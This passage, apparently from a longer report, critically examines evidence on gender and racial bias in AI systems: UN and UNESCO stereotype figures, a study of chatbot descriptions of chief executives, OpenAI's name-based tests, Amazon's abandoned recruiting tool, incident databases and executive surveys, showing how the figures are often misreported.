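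A study's conclusion also depends on its rule for what counts as bias. *What's in a Name?* (2024) applied 28 word lists to 1,400 recommendation letters that ChatGPT wrote for people with common American names. Without a correction for the number of tests, chance alone would produce one or two apparent differences across 28 lists. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* examined letters for applicants to surgical training and found no significant gender difference in length or in broad measures of language, but small differences in categories such as auxiliary verbs and personal pronouns. A reader could fairly call that result either "no meaningful bias" or "subtle bias".

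Researchers often leave the rule for counting stereotypes vague. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and found that 82% gave no working definition of bias. About 80% of the papers studied gender and only 30% studied race or ethnicity, so counts of racial stereotypes have less research behind them.

The analyst also needs a standard for an unbiased result. Suppose 88% of a country's nurses are women, and an image generator draws women in 95 of 100 pictures of nurses. That share is 45 percentage points above an equal split but only 7 points above the share in the actual workforce. If the developer adjusts the generator to draw 50 women and 50 men, the result matches an equal split but is 38 points below the workforce share.

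The right standard depends on what the picture is for. A careers brochure might reasonably show as many men as women, while an illustration of a typical hospital ward should probably show the mix of people found on a real one. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it had drawn Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms, where variety was plainly the wrong aim. Some prompts have no real-world share to compare with, so workforce statistics could not justify a skewed result. For example, according to the Gender Equity Policy Institute, language models asked for an "intelligent" person mostly produce men, and for a "beautiful" one mostly women.

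### The UN's one in five

The most widely repeated stereotype count of 2026 comes from UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality. Its *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people*, published in June, states that when language models completed sentences beginning with a person's gender, about 20% of the responses were sexist or misogynistic. Some portrayed women as sex objects or as their husbands' property. The UN's news service reported the figure as "about one in five" in Carmo's *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*.

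UN Women named neither the study nor the models. Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* (2026) attributes the figure to research by UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organisation, and UNDP's *AI, gender bias and development* credits the sentence-completion finding to a 2024 UNESCO study. That study tested OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2, according to TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study shows generative AI likely to propagate negative stereotypes* (2024). GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the other two were public by the summer of 2023, so the models were about three to seven years old when UN Women quoted the result.

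The models also differed a great deal. NDTV's *AI Tools By OpenAI, Meta Show Sexist Stereotypes, Says UNESCO* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 was less biased than the other two. According to nadja.co's *Generative AI shows clear gender and racial bias, UNESCO finds* (2024), when the researchers asked for sentences about gay people, 70% of Llama 2's output and 60% of GPT-2's was negative. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had adjusted using human feedback, gave positive or neutral content more than 80% of the time for every subject tested. A negative sentence is not necessarily a stereotype, so these percentages cannot be compared directly with the one-in-five figure. They do show why a single figure for "language models" can mislead. For example, if two models wrote sexist completions 28% of the time and a third did so 4% of the time, the average of 20% would not match any of the three.

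The prompts also made prejudice likely. The published completions about gay people begin with phrases such as "The gay person was regarded as". A truthful continuation might well report a prejudice, because the past tense suggests a description of what society used to think. If the sentences about women began the same way, some of the completions counted as misogynistic may have been descriptions of misogyny. That would not excuse all of them, but the prompts' wording makes the figure a poor guide to what a model writes when a user asks for help with an email.

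UN Women repeated a real finding, but it was about how three old models completed sentences that researchers had designed to expose bias, not about the chatbots people were using in June 2026. To learn how those chatbots behave, researchers would have to run the same prompts on them and report each model's results separately.

### How chatbots describe chief executives

For *How The Story Gets Told* (2026), the executive recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates worked with EqualVoice, a gender-equality initiative of the Swiss media company Ringier. In the second half of 2025, they asked five current models about 183 chief executives from large listed companies. The models were ChatGPT 5, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and two of Anthropic's Claude 4 series. The sample included all the current female chief executives in each stock index, some who had recently left, and a similar number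 of men from similar industries. The eight ordinary-sounding questions covered matters such as what the person was best known for, their leadership style and any controversies.

EqualVoice's software flagged 2,647 possible cases of gender bias in the answers. Staff at Russell Reynolds reviewed them and rejected 1,200, nearly half. Of the remaining 1,447, 94% concerned women.

| Kind of wording | Share of the 1,447 cases, about women | Share of the 1,447 cases, about men |
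|---|---|---|
| Unneeded gender label, such as "female CEO" | 38% | none |
| Achievement presented as notable because of gender | 29% | under 1% |
| Traits stereotyped by gender, such as "nurturing" | 27% | 5% |
| Personal life overshadowing the job | 1% | 1% |

Russell Reynolds describes the 1,447 cases as 18% of all outputs, based on 8,096 responses, but each case is a fragment of text, and one response can contain several. The share of biased responses would be 18% only if no response had more than one biased fragment, and Russell Reynolds does not give the number of responses affected. If the affected responses had three fragments each on average, only about 480 responses, or 6% of the total, would contain any bias. The published method also doesn't account for 776 of the responses, since 183 people, eight questions and five models make only 7,320.

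The gap between women and men is too large for these problems to explain. If about half the responses concerned women, there were roughly 34 flagged fragments for every 100 responses about a woman and 2 for every 100 about a man. How much of that gap is bias depends on the labelling rule. The firm flagged references to being the first woman in a role, even when they were true, because it held that dwelling on them makes a leader's contribution look symbolic. That objection is reasonable for a summary of her financial results, but much weaker for a question about what she is best known for, since the accurate answer may be that she was the first woman to run the company. This label can hardly ever apply to a man, and writers seldom call anyone a "male CEO" when about nine in ten chief executives are men. References to being the first woman and gendered job titles together make up about two-thirds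 of all the cases.

The figures for stereotyped traits are better evidence, because a model could call a man nurturing just as easily as a woman, but women were called nurturing more than five times as often. Still, these were real people with different careers and press coverage, and some may describe themselves in such terms. A paired test would have avoided this problem. Russell Reynolds recommends that clients try a simple version on text about female leaders by substituting a male colleague's name and checking whether the sentence still sounds right.

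The firm also calls the models a "bias amplifier", which goes beyond its evidence. In 2025 it had studied press coverage of nearly 750 chief executives and found that women faced more scrutiny. To show amplification, it would need to count the same kinds of wording in the press and find them less often there than in the chatbots' answers. The models may be reproducing the bias in press coverage, or even reducing it.

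Both partners have a commercial interest in the subject. Russell Reynolds advises boards on choosing chief executives, and several of its recommendations concern succession planning. The study also promotes EqualVoice's software to organisations for checking AI-written text about leaders. The same firm's staff decided which flags to keep, and they reviewed only text that the software had flagged, so the count omits any bias the software missed. To their credit, they discarded nearly half the flags and acknowledged that the language was mostly neutral or positive.

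### Younger women in pictures and résumés

Choosing between equal shares and real shares as the standard is easier for age than for occupation. Many more nurses are women than men, so the two standards give different answers. But the US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, so for age the two standards nearly coincide. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), a peer-reviewed study in *Nature*, uses this overlap.

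Researchers examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb and other sites. Women looked younger than men on every platform. Among celebrities whose true ages were known, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia, so mistakes by people or software in guessing ages cannot explain the pattern. For ordinary occupations, the researchers compared Google's image results with census data for each industry. In sales, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google's images showed the men as older. The age gap was also wider for better-paid and higher-status occupations, although these correlations were weak, at around 0.1 where 1 is a perfect correlation.

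Most of these pictures are photographs, so they show the material that AI developers train on more than what AI systems produce. To study AI output, Guilbeault and colleagues used text. In GPT-2, social roles more strongly linked with men were also more strongly linked with older people, with a correlation of 0.87. Nature Asia reports that they then had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations under 16 men's and women's names. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. When it rated the résumés, it gave higher marks to older men.

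A difference of 1.6 years is modest, and the model has little opportunity to introduce it when users supply their own dates of birth and employment. It could matter more when the model fills in missing details, because younger candidates tend to have less experience. The comparison also depends on choosing men's and women's names from the same generations, since Linda suggests an older woman than Emma does.

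The higher marks for older men are compatible with the hiring tests, in which most models since 2024 have slightly favoured women. Gao and colleagues gave both copies of each application the same age and work history, so their test would not detect bias in a model that assigns women younger ages and then marks them down for inexperience.

### Stereotypes in everyday conversations

Eloundou and colleagues measured how often stereotypes appear in responses to real ChatGPT requests, rather than to tasks chosen by researchers, such as sentence completions and questions about chief executives. They took the first message of real conversations and had six OpenAI models answer it again under different user names, which ChatGPT can store and take into account. They compared two genders and four races over millions of exchanges. They used another language model to judge whether each pair of answers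 reinforced a harmful stereotype, for instance by advising John to become a doctor and Mary to become a nurse.

Some of those differences are accidents, because a chatbot may recommend nursing to John on its next attempt. The researchers therefore subtracted the reverse cases:

net stereotype rate = (stereotyped pairs − reverse-stereotyped pairs) / all pairs

If 30 pairs in 1,000 fit the stereotype and 25 go against it, the net rate is 0.5%. The callback gap in hiring tests uses the same subtraction.

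Across randomly selected English prompts, the net rate of gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5-turbo's rate exceeded 2%, while the other five models' rates stayed below 1% on every task. The answers did not differ significantly in accuracy or clarity by gender or race. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes, with exceptions such as recommending an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

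Twenty per cent is at least 200 times as high as these everyday rates, but the figures are compatible. Many everyday prompts leave no room for a stereotype. In OpenAI's study, for example, GPT-4o-mini gave Melissa and Anthony the same answer, 11, to "What is 44:4". A rate calculated over all conversations includes many such prompts, while UNESCO's provocative sentence openings include none. The UNESCO figure also counts single completions, whereas OpenAI's counts differences between two answers. If a model told every user the same sexist joke, OpenAI's method would record no difference.

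Before its final training, GPT-4o-mini gave different answers about "44:4" to users named Melissa and Anthony. Melissa's answer described it as a ratio of adults to infants, while Anthony's related it to chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Across four models, stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards preferred answers. This is stronger evidence for the effect of post-training than the hiring study by Gao and colleagues, because it compares the same models before and after.

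OpenAI was measuring its own products, and outsiders cannot repeat the study on the same private conversations. The researchers checked the labelling model's judgments against people's, using public conversations. The two agreed closely on gender but less well on race, so the racial figures are less reliable. Replaying only the first message misses any bias that builds up over a long exchange. Like other name tests, the method also misses bias linked to how different groups write or what they ask about. A rate of 0.1%, or one pair in a thousand, could still add up to a lot of stereotypes across hundreds of millions of users, even if no single user would notice.

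These percentages describe models from 2024 and earlier and do not measure later ones. OpenAI still uses the method, and its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with that model in 2026, includes a first-person fairness evaluation where readers can look for a more recent figure.

Other scores in these documents are easy to mistake for bias rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responds safely to deliberately difficult requests, and warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI separated difficult prompts from prompts that resemble real use. On the difficult set, GPT-5.5 scored an unexpectedly low 0.868 for hateful content. OpenAI traced this to requests to translate text containing disallowed material, which its rules permit but the labelling had counted as hateful. Scores on neither set of prompts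 measure whether a chatbot gives women and men different advice.

### The harm in a description

Ghosh and Wilson distinguish two kinds of harm. In an allocative harm, someone loses an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a loan, because of who they are. A representational harm is an unfair portrayal that may lead people to form negative stereotypes. Stereotype counts measure material that can cause representational harm. A girl who asks for career ideas and reads only about caring professions has reason to complain even if no employer turns her down. So does a woman whose biography treats her gender as her main achievement.

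Counting stereotypes in generated text cannot show whether anyone lost a job or a loan because of them. It is unclear from the study of letters for surgical training whether the people who read applications would notice the small differences in wording or act on them. To find out, a researcher would have to give the letters to those readers and compare their decisions.

In an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues with 459 people from a nationally representative American sample, those who searched Google for images of occupations showed stronger age-related gender bias in their beliefs and hiring preferences. This is good evidence that stereotyped pictures can change what people think. However, the participants made no real hiring decisions, and they viewed search results rather than AI-generated images.

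## Practitioner reports and lists of known incidents

People who build, test or use an AI system can see things that outside researchers cannot. For example, when a retail chain buys a résumé screener, a developer at the vendor knows what data went into it, which versions failed and what the internal tests found. A recruiter at the chain knows whether colleagues ever read past the top ten names. Such people often notice a problem before anyone has measured it, and they are the only ones who can notice problems in a system that never leaves the company.

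Practitioners also see only part of the hiring process. The developer may never learn whom the employer hired. The recruiter sees the shortlist but rarely the applicants who were screened out, and the shortlist alone can be misleading. If equally qualified men and women apply and the screener marks the women down, the women who still get through will tend to be stronger than the men, because they needed better qualifications to pass. A recruiter who is impressed by them may conclude that the screener is good at finding women.

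Small gaps are hard to notice even for a recruiter who sees every decision. Suppose the screener advances 32% of men and 30% of women on average, and the recruiter reviews batches of 100 men and 100 women. By chance alone, women will advance at a higher rate than men in about a third of these batches. Practitioners are much more likely to spot a strange rule than a small difference in rates.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

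Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool became famous for its strange rules. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

According to five people familiar with the project, Amazon began building programs in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, made 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. One of the five people said it also favoured verbs more common on male engineers'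 résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat the gendered terms neutrally but had no guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

There are good reasons to believe the insiders' account. Its details are specific and fit the way such models learn, and Amazon declined to discuss the technical problems but did not deny them. Amazon said only that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". The insiders said that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked, so the two accounts may differ only in what they count as evaluating a candidate.

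Dastin did not report selection rates for men and women, how many stars the word "women's" took off a rating, how many people the tool rated, or whether anyone missed an interview because of it. His sources did not name the two colleges. Amazon has never published the models or their training data, or compared the ratings with its recruiters' own choices. The report is therefore strong evidence that an experimental system was biased, but it gives almost no basis for judging how large the bias was or how it affected hiring.

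The cause of the bias is less certain than most retellings imply. Amazon trained the models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, but Dastin does not say what the models were predicting. They may have copied the preferences of Amazon's recruiters if they learned to recognise the people it had hired. But if they learned to recognise a typical applicant, they could have favoured men because more men had applied, even if the recruiters had been fair.

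Bias was not the only reason Amazon gave up on the tool. According to the insiders, it often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. Later accounts tend to leave this out. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, an entry in a collection of examples, attributes the decision to the risk of further discrimination. Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025), in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, write that Amazon dropped the tool after it was found to favour men systematically. Both rely on the Reuters story, so the three accounts amount to one source. That story depended on the insiders, because outsiders had no access to the tool.

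### What testers, HR staff and developers report

Surveys reach far more practitioners than a journalist can interview, but they collect much less information from each. They also tend to mix what people have seen with what they believe. Three surveys cover different groups. The software testing company Applause (2023) asked digital testers around the world about generative AI. In February 2022, SHRM surveyed a random sample of its members, who work in human resources (HR). In late 2024, Malik and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency, surveyed people who develop and manage AI systems.

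| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | over 3,100 testers | had "experienced responses or content they considered biased" | 47% | own experience |
| Applause | the same testers | were concerned that bias may affect AI content | 90% | worry |
| SHRM | HR staff whose organisations use automation or AI | tools had ended up "accidentally overlooking or excluding qualified applicants or employees" | 19% | organisation's experience |
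| SHRM | the same HR staff | tools improve their ability to reduce bias in hiring | 30% | opinion |
| Malik and colleagues | 61 AI practitioners | diverse and inclusive data reduces bias | 87% | belief |
| Malik and colleagues | the same practitioners | their organisations audit datasets for bias | 41% | organisation's practice |

Of these figures, the testers' 47% comes closest to first-hand observation of bias. But each tester decided what to call biased, and Applause did not report which groups the content favoured. A tester might have counted a sexist joke, a political slant or a cultural assumption. Applause's *Generative AI Use Is Growing* reports one question that did mention gender, which asked whether AI applications serve a diverse enough audience by age, gender, nationality and ability. In reply, 42% said yes, 50% said somewhat and 10% said no, but these answers are opinions about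 the products rather than reports of bias the testers had seen.

The 47% is also a share of people, not of responses. If one response in 100 contained something a tester would call biased, a tester who read about 63 responses would have a 47% chance of seeing at least one. If the rate were one in 1,000, the tester would have to read about 635 to have the same chance. The survey result is compatible with either rate, because Applause did not report how many responses each tester had read.

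Applause's *Survey Examines User Perceptions About Generative AI* found in March 2024 that 50% of respondents had seen content they considered biased. This figure can rise even while chatbots improve, because people have had more time to come across such content. The sample of 6,361 also differed from the 2023 sample, as it included ordinary consumers and software developers as well as testers. Applause sells AI testing, so it benefits when customers worry about bias. If the same testers answered the 2023 questions about concern and experience, at least 43% of them were concerned about bias but didn't report seeing any.

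SHRM's 19% figure does not show gender or racial bias, because the finding doesn't specify the gender or race of the qualified candidates who were excluded. A filter that recognises "bachelor's degree" but not "BSc" will overlook qualified men and women alike. The figure also covers only organisations that use automation or AI for HR, nearly a quarter of those surveyed. HR Brew's headline, *Nearly one-fifth of HR professionals say qualified candidates were excluded*, presents it as a share of all HR professionals. If everyone at an organisation with such tools answered the question, the 19% represents about 80 of the 1,688 people surveyed, or roughly 5%.

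The true share of organisations with this problem could well be higher than 19%. Somebody has to look through the rejected applications to discover that software has rejected a good applicant, and 64% of the HR professionals said their tools filter out unqualified applicants automatically. Organisations that never check will truthfully report no mistakes, so they will look better in the survey than those that check carefully and find some.

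In a survey by Paylocity, a company that sells HR software, 85% of HR leaders were confident that their AI tools treat candidates fairly. Yet the challenge they named most often, at 26%, was qualified candidates getting screened out before a human sees them. Leaders who have not reviewed the rejected candidates cannot know whether this affects men and women equally.

The developers' survey is the weakest evidence of the three about bias itself, although developers are the people best placed to find it. Malik and colleagues recruited through professional networks, mailing lists and social media, and got 61 replies. About half the respondents had between one and five years' experience. The survey covers their beliefs, practices and difficulties, but not how often they had found a biased system. The 41% who said their organisations audit datasets, about 25 people, did not report what the audits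 had found. Even if the sample had been random, the margin of error on that percentage would be 12 percentage points either way.

In the survey, 57% of the practitioners chose the difficulty of recognising and reducing unconscious bias as a challenge of creating inclusive AI systems, which is a reason for caution about everyone else's confidence. A middle option between counting beliefs and interviewing five insiders would be to ask each respondent which system produced the last biased result they saw themselves, which group it harmed, and whether it happened again when they repeated the test.

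### How 44% of biased systems became 44% of systems

Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi, at the University of California, Berkeley, compiled a list of published cases. In a 2021 article for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, they reported analysing "around 133 biased systems" dating from 1988 onwards. Of these, 59 (about 44%) showed gender bias, and 34 (about 26%) showed both gender and racial bias.

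*Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, from the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender & Leadership, collects documented examples to help business leaders see how bias can arise. Smith and Rustagi gathered 133 AI systems that had already been reported as biased and sorted them by the kind of bias, but did not test the systems themselves.

Reports of the finding soon dropped the word. In June 2024, UN Women stated in an explainer that the Berkeley centre had analysed 133 AI systems in different industries and found gender bias in about 44% of them. Donzel (2026) used the claim as a headline, *44% of AIs contain gender bias*, and called the five-year-old analysis recent. In June 2026, UN Women opened its statement on AI with the same figure, again attributing it to a study of 133 AI systems. Carmo repeated it for UN News, directly after a sentence saying that evidence suggests the problem is widespread.

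The 74 systems not counted as gender-biased were on the list because of some other bias. A reader of the UN version would naturally assume instead that researchers had examined 133 systems and found no gender bias in those 74. If the list were a sample of AI systems in general, as the UN version implies, the share with a bias of any kind would be 100%.

The 44% is a share of the systems on the list, so it doesn't measure prevalence, the share of all systems in use that are biased. Even if all 133 systems are still in use and the list includes every biased system in the world, the 44% would be the same whether there are 200 AI systems in use or 20,000. The 59 systems with gender bias would make up about 30% of the total in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

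The true share could also be higher than 44%, because no such list is complete. If 10,000 of the 20,000 systems had a gender bias that nobody had reported, the prevalence would be just over 50%, but Smith and Rustagi's figure would not change. The figure is therefore not evidence that gender bias is either rare or widespread.

The 44% figure, even as a share of known biased systems, depends on who collected the cases and where they looked. A centre for gender equity may hear about more cases involving women, and it invites the public to send in examples. Ghosh and Wilson's review found that academic papers on AI bias study gender far more often than race, so a list built only from such papers might contain a larger share of gender cases.

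### How cases reach a list

Larger lists have the same limitation. The AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions, held 1,460 incidents in 2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to pick out incidents from the news, and it held 9,218.

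Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and an entry in one of these databases. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The people or software that maintain the database then have to find the report and classify it as fitting the database's definition. A woman whom the retail chain's screener wrongly rejects usually won't detect the harm, because she receives only a standard rejection email.

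The losses multiply across the six filters. If one kind of harm had an 80% chance of passing each filter, perhaps because it involves a famous American company, about 26% of cases would reach the list. With a 50% chance at each filter, only 1.6% would. If the two kinds were equally common, the first would appear about 17 times as often.

Language and location affect the odds that an incident is listed. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, another public list, were in the United States and only 5.9% were in China, which has about four times as many people. As an example of a harm unlikely to be listed, Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender replaces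 the model without anyone having named the problem.

The contents of the AI Incident Database also depend on what a small number of people read. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 84% came from 123 named contributors. As far as its staff can tell, most contributors send in articles they happen to come across. Richards, Benn and Zilka (*From Incidents to Insights*, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the database and found between one and 58 reports for each. They warn that this kind of selection heavily affects its statistics.

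Companies seldom supply the missing information. Since the database's editors began recording official responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have received one, according to Richards and colleagues. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The law requires those filings to cover risks that matter to investors, which rarely include a job applicant losing an interview.

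The kind of harm also affects whether it is recorded. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over time are unlikely to appear. A chatbot that insults one user can make the news the same day, but a screener that advances women two percentage points less often than men could deprive hundreds of women of interviews and may never produce an event that any of them could report.

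Even the number of incidents depends on the counting rules. The OECD's software groups articles published within a four-day window, so a case that returns to the news a month later may be counted twice. Allmendinger and colleagues kept only 6,129 incidents from that source after removing reports with no actual harm, combining reports of the same event and assigning overlapping cases to the other databases.

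The number of reported incidents can also rise because a technology is used more, as Mengesha and colleagues show with self-driving vehicles. Incidents reported to the American road-safety regulator rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the distance driven roughly tripled, by their estimate, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Nobody keeps an equivalent count of the job applications that AI systems screen. If reports of biased hiring software doubled next year, the cause could be worse software, more employers buying it, or more journalists asking about it.

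Lists of incidents provide little information about rates, even when the harm is serious and the cases are well documented. By the end of 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, had compiled ten American cases of wrongful arrest after mistaken face recognition. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how common such arrests are but gave up because nobody has a full count of the searches by state and local police, so ten is a minimum. To show a racial difference in the rate, a researcher would also need the number of searches for each racial group.

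### What a list is good for

One well-documented case is enough to show that software can discriminate, even if it has no prejudices. A list of cases can also show the variety of forms bias takes. Of the 59 systems that Smith and Rustagi classed as gender-biased, about 70% gave women and non-binary people worse service, such as less accurate voice recognition. About 62% allocated resources, information or opportunities unfairly. These percentages are approximate, since some others in the same breakdown don't correspond to a whole number of systems.

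The quality of the entries varies. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms, and an allegation can remain well known after an investigation fails to support it. Smith and Rustagi's article begins with a credit card company that gave Smith almost half her husband's limit, although her credit score was slightly better and their income, expenses and debts were the same. Its next example is the similar complaint about the Apple Card, in which New York's regulator found no unlawful discrimination. Smith's case is a first-hand observation and a fair reason to investigate the company, but it compares only two people. The Berkeley list labels its sources by type, so readers can tell a peer-reviewed study from a news story.

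Cases are most useful for the mechanisms they suggest. Smith and Rustagi describe Gild, a hiring platform that ranked programmers partly by how much time they spent sharing and developing code on sites such as GitHub. Women do more unpaid care work, which leaves less time for this, and some women use male identities online to avoid harassment. The article gives no figures for the effect on Gild's rankings, so the example shows how such a measure could penalise women but not by how much. Besides changing the names on résumés, an auditor who knows about Gild and Amazon can add a women's chess club, swap in a women's college, or remove a year of GitHub activity, and see whether a résumé screener's score changes.

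## What executives say in surveys about AI bias

Consultancies, recruiters and software companies regularly survey senior managers about AI bias, but they ask different questions. Some ask whether a manager worries about bias, some whether AI in general is biased, and some whether the manager's own organisation has come across it. A manager may answer yes to one question and no to another. For example, a retail chain's chief executive might worry about bias after reading about Amazon's recruiting tool and believe that most AI is biased, but truthfully report that nobody has found any bias in the chain's own hiring screener.

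### Worry about bias

At the end of 2024, the business school IMD, Microsoft Switzerland and EqualVoice surveyed executives about generative AI, and 72% said they were concerned about bias in it. *Mind the Gap*, their white paper, defines bias as systematic errors that lead to unfair outcomes, such as favouring one arbitrary group of users over others. This definition covers age, language and disability as well as gender and race, and respondents may not have seen it before they answered.

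The three partners emailed the survey to their own networks, and some of their senior staff then posted it on LinkedIn. Of the 528 people who opened it, 469 answered the first question and 261 reached the questions about themselves at the end. People in touch with a gender-equality initiative probably think about bias more than most managers do, so the 72% may well overstate concern among executives in general.

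In the same survey, 76% of executives were optimistic about AI's potential to do good. If the same people answered both questions, at least 48% were both optimistic about AI and concerned about bias. When asked whether generative AI would increase bias or help to reduce it, executives leaned slightly towards reducing it on average. Some of the 72% who were concerned about bias may therefore expect AI to make decisions fairer overall.

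*Bias in Generative AI* (2025), IMD's summary of its own survey, changes two of the results by counting only respondents who strongly agreed with a statement as agreeing with it. In the survey, only 5% strongly agreed with the statement "I feel competent in observing/catching bias in GenAI", while 30% thought they would struggle to spot bias. The remaining 65% or so presumably gave milder or neutral answers, but the summary reports that only 5% feel confident in their ability to identify bias. Similarly, the white paper reports that 9% strongly agree that their organisation's existing framework helps to reduce bias, while the summary reports that just 9% believe such frameworks have any effect.

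Even the white paper words one of its main results in two ways. In one place it says that 71% do not believe their organisation is doing enough about bias, and in another that 71% believe it is not doing enough. Only the first wording would include respondents with no opinion.

Boris Groysberg and Colleen Ammerman of Harvard Business School surveyed women in one of the school's courses for senior executives in late 2025. Their Miami Herald article, *International Women's Day* (2026), reports that most respondents were concerned about AI systems absorbing society's inequities, but gives neither a percentage nor the number of respondents. About half thought AI would help women's careers, about a third were unsure, and very few were certain it would do harm.

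The article draws mainly on answers the women wrote in their own words, so readers can at least see what they meant by bias. Some feared that biased tools would make hiring decisions with less and less supervision. Others mentioned stereotypes, or sexualised and violent content aimed at women. A single percentage for "concerned about bias" would have grouped these different concerns together.

### How one set of answers became 9%, 33%, 67% and "nearly all"

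Resume Builder, a website for people writing résumés, commissioned a survey of 948 "business leaders" in October 2024 through the online polling platform Pollfish. Respondents had to be over 25, have a degree and a household income of at least $75,000, and work as a manager or above at a company with more than 21 employees. They also had to know about their company's hiring. Under these criteria, the "business leaders" could have included store managers at a retail chain.

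The results on bias cover only companies that already used AI in hiring, which were 51% of the total, or about 480 respondents.

| How often AI produces biased recommendations | Share of respondents | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 9% | 9% |
| Often | 24% | 33% |
| Sometimes | 34% | 67% |
| Rarely | 30% | 97% |
| Never | 4% | 101%, because of rounding |

Published accounts of the survey have used every row of the running total. TelecomTalk's *68 Percent of Companies to Utilise AI for Hiring by 2025* reported that 9% of companies "express concerns about AI bias". The Interview Guys' *83% of Companies Will Use AI Resume Screening by 2025* put 67% in its headline and also reported that a third of companies see bias frequently or constantly. Resume Builder itself announced that nearly all companies believe AI produces biased recommendations. Counting from the bottom of the table, one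 could report just as correctly that a third of companies say their AI is rarely or never biased.

The result depends most on whether "rarely" counts as a yes, which changes it by 30 points. One manager might use "rarely" to mean one recommendation in ten, and another might use it to mean one in a thousand. "Always" could mean either that every recommendation is biased or that no system is ever completely free of bias. It is also unclear whether respondents were judging their own company's software or AI hiring tools in general.

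The headlines also tend to omit the words "that use AI in hiring". Measured against all 948 respondents, "nearly all" becomes about half, the third about 17%, and the 9% less than 5%. The remaining respondents worked at companies that were not using AI to hire, and did not say that it was unbiased.

TelecomTalk's version also presents a finding about how often bias occurs as one about whether companies are concerned about it. In a separate result from the same Resume Builder survey, 46% of companies planning to use AI in hiring by 2025 feared that it might introduce bias based on factors such as age, gender or race. By contrast, nearly all current users thought AI was biased at least occasionally. The questions differed as well as the groups, and a manager can believe that a tool is rarely biased and not worry about it.

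When Resume Builder asked what kinds of bias AI introduces, 30% named gender and 26% race or ethnicity, fewer than named age (47%) or socioeconomic background (44%). If those percentages refer to all of the roughly 480 users, about 145 people named gender and 125 named race, or 15% and 13% of everyone surveyed. Respondents could evidently choose several kinds, and the results do not show how often they thought each kind occurred or which group they thought it harmed. A manager who believed the software favoured women, as many newer models do in name tests, would also have chosen gender.

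Resume.org's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* (2025) reports on a similar survey, conducted in August 2025, of 1,399 full-time American workers, again recruited through Pollfish. They held management-level positions and knew a good deal about hiring at their companies, but were not necessarily executives. The announcement nevertheless presents their answers as what "companies" believe and report.

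About 57% of the respondents worked at companies that used AI in hiring. Of these, 14% said it always produced biased recommendations, 25% often, 32% sometimes, 24% rarely and 5% never. The share answering "always" or "often" was 39%, compared with 33% ten months earlier. The two surveys had different eligibility requirements, so this difference is poor evidence that hiring software got worse, or even that managers' opinions of it did.

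The most commonly reported kind of bias in the 2025 survey was education, at 63%. Resume Builder had published no figure for that category. Age followed at 44%, socioeconomic background at 36%, gender at 29%, and race or ethnicity at 28%. A screener that prefers graduates may be applying a criterion the employer set, and whether that is bias depends on whether the job needs a degree.

Surveys that ask about benefits instead of faults give a very different impression. In a 2026 survey by the résumé website Resume Genius, 65% of hiring managers agreed that AI will reduce bias. AI can reduce bias even if nearly all hiring tools are sometimes biased, as long as the people they replace are more biased. But some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, so a fair test would give half the sample the statement that AI will increase bias.

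### Reports of harm from biased AI

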